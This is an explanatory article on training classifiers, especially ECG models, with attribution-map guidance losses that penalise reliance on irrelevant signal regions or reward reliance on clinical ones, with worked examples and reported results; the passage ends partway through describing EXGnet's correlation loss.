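# Training Neural Networks with Explanation Maps So That They Rely on Clinically Relevant Signal Regions

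## ECG recordings, attribution maps and the guidance loss

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, such as heart recordings paired with diagnoses. Ordinary training penalizes only wrong labels, so the network may rely on any part of the input that helps it predict the right one, including parts no doctor would consult. Training with explanation maps also penalizes reliance on the wrong parts of the input. At each training step, a program computes an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the network's output. The program then compares this map with a guidance mask, which marks regions that should matter or regions that should not. The mismatch is called the guidance loss, and training reduces it together with the errors in diagnosis.

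Researchers have used explanation maps to train neural networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), other time series and medical images. Some methods penalise reliance on irrelevant regions, while others reward reliance on relevant ones. Some researchers doubt that a better map means a better model. Others leave out the map and train the network directly to be insensitive to changes in irrelevant regions.

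### What an ECG records

An ECG measures the heart's electrical activity at the skin. In a standard resting recording, ten electrodes yield twelve voltage traces, called leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different direction. Six are chest leads (V1 to V6) and six are limb leads. A computer stores the recording as a table of numbers. *IECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) trains an ECG model whose input is 12 leads of 5,000 values each, which is ten seconds at 500 measurements per second.

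Each heartbeat produces a sequence of deflections in the trace. The small P wave comes first, when the upper chambers (the atria) activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave appears as the ventricles recover. The highest point of the QRS complex is usually the R peak, and the time from one R peak to the next is the RR interval. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. In adults, it normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds, according to Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*.

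First-degree atrioventricular block is a PR interval above 200 milliseconds. LITFL's *First Degree Heart Block*, a page in an online ECG library, explains that the signal from the atria still arrives, but late, and that the condition is benign on its own. At 500 measurements per second, 200 milliseconds is 100 values, so a clinician can tell whether the block is present from a short stretch before each QRS complex, and an annotator can mark that stretch.

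Atrial fibrillation, in which the atria fire without coordination, is harder to mark. Clinicians look for missing P waves and irregular RR intervals. A missing P wave has to be marked where the wave should have been, and small fibrillatory waves can mimic P waves there, most visibly in lead V1. Irregular RR intervals have no single location, because the irregularity shows only across several beats. *Statistical and Diagnostic Properties of pRRx Parameters in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* gives the minimum evidence as a full 12-lead recording of 8 to 10 seconds, or an episode of at least 30 seconds on a single strip. A mask that picks out a few small regions therefore suits atrial fibrillation much less well than the first condition.

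### Four kinds of attribution map

**Input gradient.** The simplest map asks how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. For a class score S and input values x₁, x₂ and so on, the map is

mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The reasoning comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). If the score were a plain weighted sum of the inputs, the size of each weight would show how much its input matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but near any particular input a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass produces the whole map.

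**Integrated gradients.** A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and there the function may be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to start from a baseline x′, such as a black image, walk in a straight line to the real input, average the gradients met on the way, and multiply by the distance covered:

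IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations per map and a choice of baseline.

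**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network slides small filters along its input, and each filter in a late layer produces a channel, a row of values (or a grid, for images) that shows where the filter responded. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, weights each channel by its average gradient for one class, adds the weighted channels and discards negative results:

wₖ = average over positions i of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i)

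map(i) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i))

Here Aₖ(i) is the value of channel k at position i. Suppose a late layer has two channels and four positions, with the following invented values.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, values | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Channel 1, gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2, values | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Channel 2, gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
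| Weighted sum | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |

At position 2 the sum is 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. At position 4 it is 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0 because Grad-CAM keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Grad-CAM is also coarse. If these four positions covered a ten-second ECG, each would span two and a half seconds and several heartbeats. Real networks have more positions, but a late layer is always shorter than the signal. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that Grad-CAM on an ECG mainly shows when something mattered and does not separate the leads.

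**Attention rollout.** A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens. In each layer every token takes in information from the others, in proportions that the layer's attention matrix A records. An extra token, usually written CLS, collects information for the final decision. Each layer also adds a token's old content to its new content, so Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, mix the attention matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping what it had. They then multiply across all L layers:

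Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The map is the CLS row of R. For a single layer in which CLS places 60% of its attention on one token and 40% on another, the map assigns 0.3 and 0.2 to those tokens and the remaining 0.5 to CLS itself.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the map. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a larger language model trained to judge sentiment, they compared the maps with input gradients, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also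 points out that rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, has no class in its formula. A recording with two diagnoses therefore gets the same rollout map for both.

### The general objective

Nearly every method that guides a network through its maps minimises a sum of the same form:

total loss = classification loss + guidance weight × guidance loss

The classification loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the guidance loss is large when the attribution map disagrees with the guidance mask. The guidance weight sets how much the guidance loss counts relative to the classification loss. When the weight is zero, the network is trained on the classification loss alone, as in ordinary training.

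The values in the Grad-CAM map above add up to 5, so the four positions hold 20%, 70%, 10% and 0% of the total. Suppose the mask marks only position 3 as relevant, and the guidance loss is the share of the map that falls outside the mask, here 0.9. With a classification loss of 0.3 and a guidance weight of 0.5, the total loss is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Most of that comes from the guidance term, so training will push hard to change the map, even though the label may already be right. If the mask had marked positions 1 and 2 instead, the same network would have had a guidance loss of 0.1 and a total loss of 0.35. A wrong mask will therefore push a network that already uses the relevant parts of the signal to rely on other parts.

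Versions of the guidance loss differ in the map they use, what the mask marks and how they measure disagreement between the two. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalizes the squared input gradients in regions marked irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues compare attention rollout with a mask of relevant regions. Their total loss is a weighted sum of this guidance loss and two losses that replace the classification loss, one for matching ECGs with their written reports and one for generating the reports.

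Maps built from gradients complicate training because they require a second derivative. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, using the derivative of the total loss with respect to θ. If the map is an input gradient, the guidance loss already contains the derivative ∂S/∂x. Differentiating that loss with respect to θ produces ∂²S/∂θ∂x, which measures how the input gradient changes when a weight changes.

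For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ, with S = θ²x, and the mask marks x as irrelevant. The input gradient is θ², and squaring it gives a guidance loss of θ⁴. By the chain rule, the derivative of that loss with respect to θ is 2 × θ² × 2θ = 4θ³. The factor 2θ is the second derivative ∂²S/∂θ∂x, which training needs in order to move θ in the direction that shrinks the map.

The software records the backward pass that produced the map and then differentiates through it, which takes extra memory and time. Grad-CAM also requires this, because its channel weights are averaged gradients. Integrated gradients multiply the extra memory and time by the number of steps along the path. Attention rollout needs only first derivatives, because the attention matrices are computed in the ordinary forward pass.

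### Why anyone wants guidance

A network trained on labels alone may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma, although asthma raises the risk. These patients had better outcomes in the data because they had received better care.

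Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image, with a shade that depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test set, although the same design had scored 96% on the original images. The problem was not visible in the training accuracy, but the input gradients highlighted the square.

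Whether ECG networks take shortcuts when nobody guides them is an empirical matter, and two early studies came to opposite findings.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, examined a small convolutional network that sorted single heartbeats, recorded from one lead in 47 people, into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. They mapped relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They then redistributed the scores from points in time to frequencies. In the normal beat they show, the map over time highlighted the QRS complex, where a cardiologist might want it to focus, but the map over frequencies gave a large part of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the mean of the signal.

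Across all five categories in the test set, the mean had the highest relevance of any frequency in 44.3% of beats. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a majority, though it is under half; the share was higher among normal beats. The figure counts only how often the mean came first, not how much of the total relevance it held or how far accuracy would fall if it were subtracted from every beat. Still, no diagnostic rule for these categories uses the mean. The finding is also a problem for guidance, because the time map of that normal beat would have scored well against a mask marking the QRS complex as relevant, and the reliance on the mean would have gone unnoticed.

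A year earlier, *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) had reported a more reassuring result with a much larger model, which other researchers had trained on more than two million 12-lead recordings from Brazil. Bender and colleagues computed integrated gradients for 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals: 200 with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block (a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex) and 200 normal. Averaged over many beats, the maps resembled textbook descriptions of the two conditions. In normal recordings, the P waves had strongly negative relevance for atrial fibrillation, so a visible P wave counted against the diagnosis. For left bundle branch block, the relevance was concentrated on the QRS complex. A German database gave similar results.

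The agreement had limits. Relevance tended to concentrate in parts of a recording with noise or a drifting baseline. In one patient with atrial fibrillation, it clustered around an artefact in lead V1, and the model's predicted probability of the condition was about 0.008. Bender and colleagues also could not tell whether an R peak was relevant to atrial fibrillation because of its shape or its distance from the next one.

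Both findings can be true because the models differed in size, task and, above all, training data. Later work tends to support Bender and colleagues. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, averaged input gradients across groups of patients and found good agreement with cardiologists' rules for four conditions. However, three of the four map types they compared were biased towards the R peak even when the network's task was to measure a different wave. Guidance may therefore have little to correct on clean recordings if the training set is large and varied. It has more to correct when the data come from a few dozen people, or when noise makes the network rely on parts of the signal outside the heartbeat.

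## The case for penalising reliance on misleading regions

A clinician who reviews a network's attribution maps can mark what the network should use or what it should ignore. Some researchers ask only for marks on what to ignore, because people are often surer of this. No small mask can capture the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, but noise from a loose electrode is not evidence for any diagnosis, so an annotator can mark it without deciding what the diagnosis should be based on. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument for images, where the relevant region is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part and harder to specify.

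### How the penalty works

Ross and colleagues use a guidance mask with one entry for every value of every training example. The entry A_nd is 1 if value d is irrelevant to example n. It is 0 if the value may matter, or if nobody has annotated that example. Training then minimises

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the classification loss. For example n, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The loss is 0.01 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, and 2.3 if it gives it 10%.

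The middle term is the guidance loss, multiplied by the guidance weight λ₁. For each input value where the mask has a 1, it squares the derivative of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to that value. Input values where the mask has a 0 add nothing to the loss, so unannotated examples train the network in the ordinary way. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, which is a standard precaution against overfitting and doesn't involve the masks.

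Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of log probabilities because this worked best in their trials. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the network gives one class a probability p of 0.99, and its raw score for that class rises by 2 for each unit of a value marked irrelevant. The gradient of p with respect to that value is p(1 − p) × 2, or about 0.02, which squares to 0.0004. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) × 2 = −1.96, which squares to 3.84. A penalty on the gradient of p would almost disappear for confident predictions, even if all the confidence came from the value marked irrelevant.

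The example also helps explain why Ross and colleagues shrink irrelevant gradients but do not try to enlarge relevant ones. If the value were relevant, the gradient of p would still be only 0.02, and it should be small, because a tiny change in one voltage should not alter the diagnosis when an ECG plainly shows a condition. A loss that required large gradients on relevant values would penalise this network. It would also need a target size for those gradients, which no one knows in advance, whereas the target for irrelevant gradients is zero.

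The penalty discourages the use of marked values without forbidding it. Deleting these values would be simpler, but Ross and colleagues point out that human masks can be imprecise. Altering the marked values instead would require someone to choose a sensible alteration for each field.

Developers normally choose settings such as the guidance weight by accuracy on validation data, which they hold back from training. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the most accurate network may be one that exploits it. Ross and colleagues instead raise the weight until the first two terms of the loss have similar sizes, which in most of their experiments meant a weight of 1,000. Making the weight ten times larger or smaller hardly changed accuracy, but a much larger weight overwhelmed the influence of the labels, and the network could only guess.

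### Tests with a known shortcut

To see whether the penalty could change what a network learns, Ross and colleagues built a set of five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone is enough to classify every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it.

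They then marked the corners as irrelevant, and the network switched to the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), but 50 (0.2%) were enough when every training batch contained annotated images. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network often used a mixture of the two rules, so a correction can be partial.

The masks also affected how many labelled images the network needed. It reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images when everything except the corners was marked irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule may be harder to learn, because its three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only four. Discouraging a network from using an easy pattern may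 therefore increase the amount of data it needs, which matters for rare heart conditions.

Ross and colleagues also applied the penalty to Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a grey square in one corner. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same as on the original digits. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network, and the same penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

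A third data set joined measurements of breast tumours to unrelated measurements of iris flowers. The network averaged 92% accuracy with the flower values present and 81% when Ross and colleagues removed them from the test data. After they marked the flower values as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) concludes that the penalty changes why a model makes its predictions. The test scores are stronger evidence for this than any explanation map, because a network that still relied on the grey square would fail when the square's shade became random. But in each case the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was, and the rest of the input contained enough information to find the right answer. A later test on chest X-rays found no benefit from this penalty, and a later proof shows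 that penalties on local gradients are reliable only for smooth models.

When nobody knows what the shortcut is, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks. After the first network is trained, a program marks the input values with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains a new network, which has to find another rule. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one with the most sensible rule. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the original accuracy. Later networks sometimes relied on the grey squares again, so the expert cannot simply take the last one.

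### Other penalties, and a reward for the right region

Rieger and colleagues replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of inputs, such as a patch of pixels, through the network. At each layer it splits the output into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. The final β and γ add up to the network's score. The guidance loss is the absolute difference between a rescaled β and a target, and the target is zero for a group marked irrelevant. This method needs no second derivative and only a little extra memory, while gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training.

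Because β is defined for a group of pixels, the method can also treat the group differently from its individual pixels. Rieger and colleagues coloured each digit according to its class and reversed the colours in the test set. Ordinary training gave 0.2% accuracy, and so did the penalty on input gradients. Penalising the contributions of single pixels, which show colour but not shape, raised accuracy to 31.0%, still a poor result. The colour occupies the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can cover one without covering the other.

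The medical test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images showed coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. A program found the patches by their colour, and training penalised any contribution they made to the network's prediction. The table gives results on test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of malignant predictions that were correct.

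| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, images with patches removed | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Over half of the small gain came from leaving out the images with patches, which needs no attribution map. The poor result for input gradients deserves some caution because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and prevented a wide search for better settings.

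Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, took the opposite approach and rewarded reliance on the right regions. Their networks answered questions about photographs. For 6% of the training data, they had maps of what people needed to see, made by volunteers who sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. HINT ranks the regions of a picture by human importance and by the gradient of the correct answer's score, then penalises the network for each pair of regions that the two rankings order differently. Because only the order matters, HINT doesn't need to specify how large a relevant gradient should be. On a test set whose common answers differed from those in training, HINT raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, to 46.7%.

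Friedrich and colleagues fitted these methods into a common scheme, in which a program selects examples and explains its predictions, a person gives feedback on the explanations, and training revises the model. The revision can penalise wrong regions, reward right ones or add altered examples to the data. They compared six methods on Decoy MNIST, on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a version with pictures of clothing, and on skin lesions. One method penalises influence functions, which use second derivatives to estimate how training examples affect a prediction. Another adds counterexamples, which are copies of training images with random values in the marked region.

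| Method | Decoy MNIST, accuracy (%) | Decoy Fashion-MNIST, accuracy (%) | Skin lesions, accuracy (%) | Decoy MNIST with arbitrary masks, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | +3.3 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | −4.2 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | −22.1 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | +17.8 |
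| Reward based on HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | +0.3 |
| No guidance, no decoy in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | | |

On the two data sets with planted squares, the original penalty on input gradients did as well as training on clean data. Training on counterexamples did almost as well without using an explanation map in the loss, but it needed more annotations.

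The reward failed on the clothing pictures, but this is weak evidence against rewards in general, because Friedrich and colleagues replaced HINT's ranking with the squared difference between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant region. This measure again requires attributions to have a particular size. Oddly, the same reward gained 21 points when the masks covered only part of the relevant region.

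For the last column of the table, Friedrich and colleagues ran a control in which they placed masks where there was neither a digit nor a grey square, so the masks carried no information about the shortcut. The penalty on contextual decomposition still gained 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks, so most of its success on this test cannot come from the annotator's knowledge. Ross and colleagues had similarly noted that penalising gradients everywhere can improve a network's performance on new data. Their own penalty depended much more on correct masks, gaining 19.9 points with them and 3.3 with arbitrary ones.

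No method improved accuracy on skin lesions, even though the explanation maps changed a great deal. Friedrich and colleagues measured the maps with a "wrong reason" score, the share of the irrelevant region where attribution exceeds a threshold. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the score fell from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. On maps from LIME, which alters parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, the score fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%.

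Friedrich and colleagues regard the lower scores as an improvement in their own right, but a doctor who cares about correct diagnoses may value them less. The maps also suggested a second possible shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had marked. If networks relied on those corners too, removing the patches alone might not help much.

### Right on Time: penalties for signals

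Signals, like the coloured digits, can contain shortcuts that have no location of their own. Suppose one hospital's ECGs carry a faint hum from the power supply, and that hospital also treats most of the patients with atrial fibrillation. The hum predicts the label, but it runs through the whole recording, so a mask over time that covered it would also cover the heartbeats.

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, deal with this by letting people mark frequencies as well as moments. Their attribution map is a modified form of integrated gradients:

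e(x) = |x − x̄| × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here x̄ is the baseline, a signal of zeros. The ordinary method multiplies by x − x̄, so a negative voltage reverses the sign of its attribution. Kraus and colleagues prevent this by using only the size of the difference.

For a shortcut at a known time, the mask a(x) is 1 at irrelevant time steps and 0 elsewhere. The guidance loss multiplies the map by the mask, squares the result and averages over the D training examples:

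time loss = (1/D) Σₓ Σₜ (eₜ(x) · aₜ(x))²

For a shortcut at a known frequency, they first apply a Fourier transform to the map. The transform rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves, and gives each frequency a complex number that records the size and timing of its wave. A second mask, â, marks irrelevant frequencies, and the loss treats the real and imaginary parts of the transformed map ê separately:

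frequency loss = (1/D) Σₓ Σ_freq [(Re ê · â_re)² + (Im ê · â_im)²]

Training adds one or both of these losses to the classification loss, each with its own guidance weight. The Fourier transform is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to update the network.

For example, suppose a signal has four values, each equal to 2, and a network computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, which responds only to the fastest alternation. Its map is (2, −2, 2, −2). The Fourier transform of this map is 8 at the fastest frequency and 0 at all others, so a mask on the fastest frequency gives a loss of 8² = 64. A network that adds the four values has the map (2, 2, 2, 2), whose transform is 8 at frequency zero and 0 elsewhere, so the same mask gives a loss of 0. A time mask cannot distinguish between the two networks, because both rely equally on all four time steps.

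The example depends on the absolute value in the map. If the signal were (2, −2, 2, −2), ordinary integrated gradients would give the alternating network the map (2, 2, 2, 2). The transform would then put the reliance at frequency zero, and the mask would not cover it.

A frequency mask can also penalise legitimate evidence. If the network uses only the second value, the map is (0, 2, 0, 0), and its transform has size 2 at every frequency, so the mask on the fastest frequency gives a loss of 4. The QRS complex is a narrow peak, so a network that uses it properly will have a map with content at many frequencies, and an annotator may have marked some of them. Kraus and colleagues suspect that their frequency penalty sometimes hides useful information, because results improved less on one of their data sets than on the others.

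The method also would not easily correct the network that Vielhaben and colleagues examined, which assigned much of its relevance to the mean of each heartbeat. The value at frequency zero in the transformed map is the sum of all attributions, so penalising it would reduce evidence of every kind. Subtracting the mean from each beat before training would be simpler.

### Results with planted signal shortcuts

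Kraus and colleagues planted shortcuts in four public classification data sets. For the time version, they replaced a stretch of each training signal with a sine wave that depended on the class. For the frequency version, they added a faint class-dependent sine wave to the whole signal. The test signals contained neither shortcut. A program made the masks from the known positions and frequencies of the shortcuts, without human judgement.

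The table gives the test accuracy of a convolutional network, averaged so that each class counts equally.

| Data set | No shortcut | Time shortcut | Time shortcut, with guidance | Frequency shortcut | Frequency shortcut, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Ford A | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Ford B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
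| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The effect is largest on the sleep data. With the time shortcut, the unguided network scored 1.00 on the training data but 0.10 on the test data, which is no better than guessing. Guidance raised the test score to 0.54, close to the 0.62 that the network reached without a shortcut. Its training score fell to 0.60, as expected if it had stopped relying on the shortcut. Guidance also raised a larger model's test score from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with 0.64 without a shortcut.

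When Kraus and colleagues planted both shortcuts in Sleep at once, test accuracy was again 0.10. Masks for the time shortcut alone raised it to 0.24. Masks for the frequency shortcut alone lowered it to 0.04, despite a perfect score on the training data. Masks for both raised it to 0.48. When training penalised only one shortcut, the network evidently switched to the other. An ECG network with several shortcuts could do the same, so a clinician who found and marked only one might see no benefit.

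The method also works for forecasting, with the map averaged over all the values the model predicts. On a data set of energy use, the planted shortcut was a copy of future values at the start of the input. One forecasting model's squared error was 1.19 with the shortcut, 0.52 after guidance and 0.26 on clean data. In the frequency version, the guided model's error was 0.21, lower than on clean data. Kraus and colleagues think the added pattern made the model more robust by varying its training data. If so, part of the improvement in such tests may have little to do with the masks.

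Training needed few annotations. With masks on 5% of the training signals, the Sleep network scored 0.53 on the time shortcut, compared with 0.54 with masks on all of them. For Fault Detection A, the scores were 0.88 with 5% and 0.93 with all. So few masks probably sufficed partly because every signal of a class in the test contained the same pattern. Artefacts in real ECGs vary from patient to patient, so 5% might not cover enough of them.

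Kraus and colleagues also tested incorrect masks, which marked random time steps or frequencies instead of the shortcut. On Fault Detection A and the energy data, performance fell only slightly with up to 10% of the feedback wrong. Random errors are the mildest kind, however. A cardiologist who always mistook small P waves for noise would push the network in the same wrong direction each time.

Kraus and colleagues had the further advantage of choosing the guidance weights on validation data without the shortcut, which would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. If all the recordings contained a natural shortcut, researchers would have to rely on something like Ross and colleagues' rule of balancing the two losses. The experiments also used single-channel signals, whereas a standard ECG has twelve leads.

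### A natural shortcut in a factory

Kraus and colleagues tested one shortcut that they had not planted. They recorded sensor data from a high-speed press that makes metal parts, and trained a network to recognise defective runs. Changing the press's speed changed the forces in the machine but not the quality of the parts. In the training data, normal and defective runs had different speeds, so the network could classify runs by their speed instead of by signs of a defect. An expert marked as irrelevant the regions of the signal that vary with speed.

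The unguided network scored 0.66 on test data in which speed no longer predicted the answer. Its maps concentrated on two regions in the middle of the signal, and masks over these raised the score to 0.78. New maps then showed the network using other regions the expert considered irrelevant. It scored 0.82 with four regions marked. A network trained on runs at the same speed, where the shortcut did not exist, scored 0.95.

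This experiment is the closest of these to clinical practice, since the shortcut arose by itself and a person had to recognise it. Guidance improved the score substantially, though the score without it varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Marking four regions instead of two raised the score from 0.78 to 0.82, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.05 and 0.06. Even with all four regions marked, the network recovered only a little over half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

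## The case for rewarding focus on clinical regions: an ECG rhythm classifier

In the factory experiment, the expert had to find the irrelevant regions a few at a time, and each correction exposed others. Rewarding reliance on relevant regions avoids this search, but someone has to specify which parts of the signal a cardiologist reads. If training pulls the attribution map towards those parts, it also pulls the map away from shortcuts elsewhere in the recording, including those nobody has noticed.

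In *EXGnet*, Showrav, Lincoln and Hasan (2025) try to train a network to rely on clinically relevant regions of an ECG without asking a cardiologist to mark them. Their network classifies heart rhythms from ten-second, single-lead recordings, and they intend it for portable devices connected to a smartphone. During training, a program computes a mask of the relevant regions from the timing of the heartbeats. The finished network doesn't need the mask, so the guidance adds no computation on the device.

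The researchers used two public data sets, taking 5,086 recordings from Chapman and 16,396 from Ningbo. Both contain normal sinus rhythm, sinus bradycardia (a slow rhythm), sinus tachycardia (a fast one), and a class that combines atrial fibrillation with atrial flutter. Chapman also has a class of other fast rhythms, atrial and supraventricular tachycardia. Ningbo instead has sinus arrhythmia, in which heartbeats originate in the normal place but are unevenly spaced.

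### A mask from the timing of heartbeats

Each recording has 5,000 values, and the network's last convolutional layer has 20 positions. The program therefore cuts the recording into 20 segments of 250 values, or half a second each, and the mask holds one number per segment.

To fill the mask, the program finds the R peaks, measures the RR intervals, and calculates the distance d between each interval and the recording's mean interval. An interval whose distance is below the average distance gets the value 0. Any other interval gets

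value = 0.8 + 0.2 × (d − d_mean) / (d_max − d_mean)

where d_mean is the average distance in the recording and d_max is the largest. Every marked interval therefore has a value between 0.8 and 1. The program assigns each value to the segment that contains the midpoint of the interval. If a segment contains two midpoints it keeps the larger value, and if it contains none it gets 0.

In the following invented example, the first R peak is at sample 100. The six intervals have a mean of 450 samples, and their average distance from that mean is 80 samples.

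| RR interval (samples) | Distance from mean | Value | Midpoint (sample) | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 0 | 300 | 2 |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | 700 | 3 |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | 1,100 | 5 |
| 600 | 150 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 7 |
| 540 | 90 | 0.83 | 2,170 | 9 |
| 360 | 90 | 0.83 | 2,620 | 11 |

For the interval of 540 samples, the calculation is 0.8 + 0.2 × (90 − 80) / (150 − 80) = 0.83. The mask marks segments 7, 9 and 11 as relevant and is 0 for the other segments in this stretch. A full ten-second recording at this heart rate would have about eleven intervals.

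### The map and the correlation loss

The attribution map is a variant of Grad-CAM. The program computes the gradient of the highest class score with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer. It multiplies each value by its gradient and averages the products over the channels at each position. It then rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

With the values from the earlier Grad-CAM example, the products are 1, 8, 2 and 0 for channel 1, and 0, −1, −3 and 0 for channel 2. Their averages are 0.5, 3.5, −0.5 and 0, which rescale to a map of 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.125. Position 4 scores 0.125 although it contributed nothing, while position 3 scores 0 because it counted against the class. A score of 0 in this map marks the lowest contribution in the recording, which may be strong evidence against the diagnosis.

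The guidance loss is the negative of the normalised cross-correlation between mask and map:

L_NCC = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ [(Aᵢⱼ − μ_A)/σ_A] × [(Bᵢⱼ − μ_B)/σ_B]

Here Aᵢⱼ is the mask and Bᵢⱼ the map for recording i at position j, N is the number of recordings, and M is the number of positions (20). The formula subtracts the mean μ from both the mask and the map and divides each by its standard deviation σ, so the loss is their correlation coefficient with the sign reversed. For the four-position map above, a mask that marks only position 2 gives a correlation of 0.97 and a loss of −0.97, while one that marks only position 3 gives a correlation of −0.51 and a loss of 0.51.

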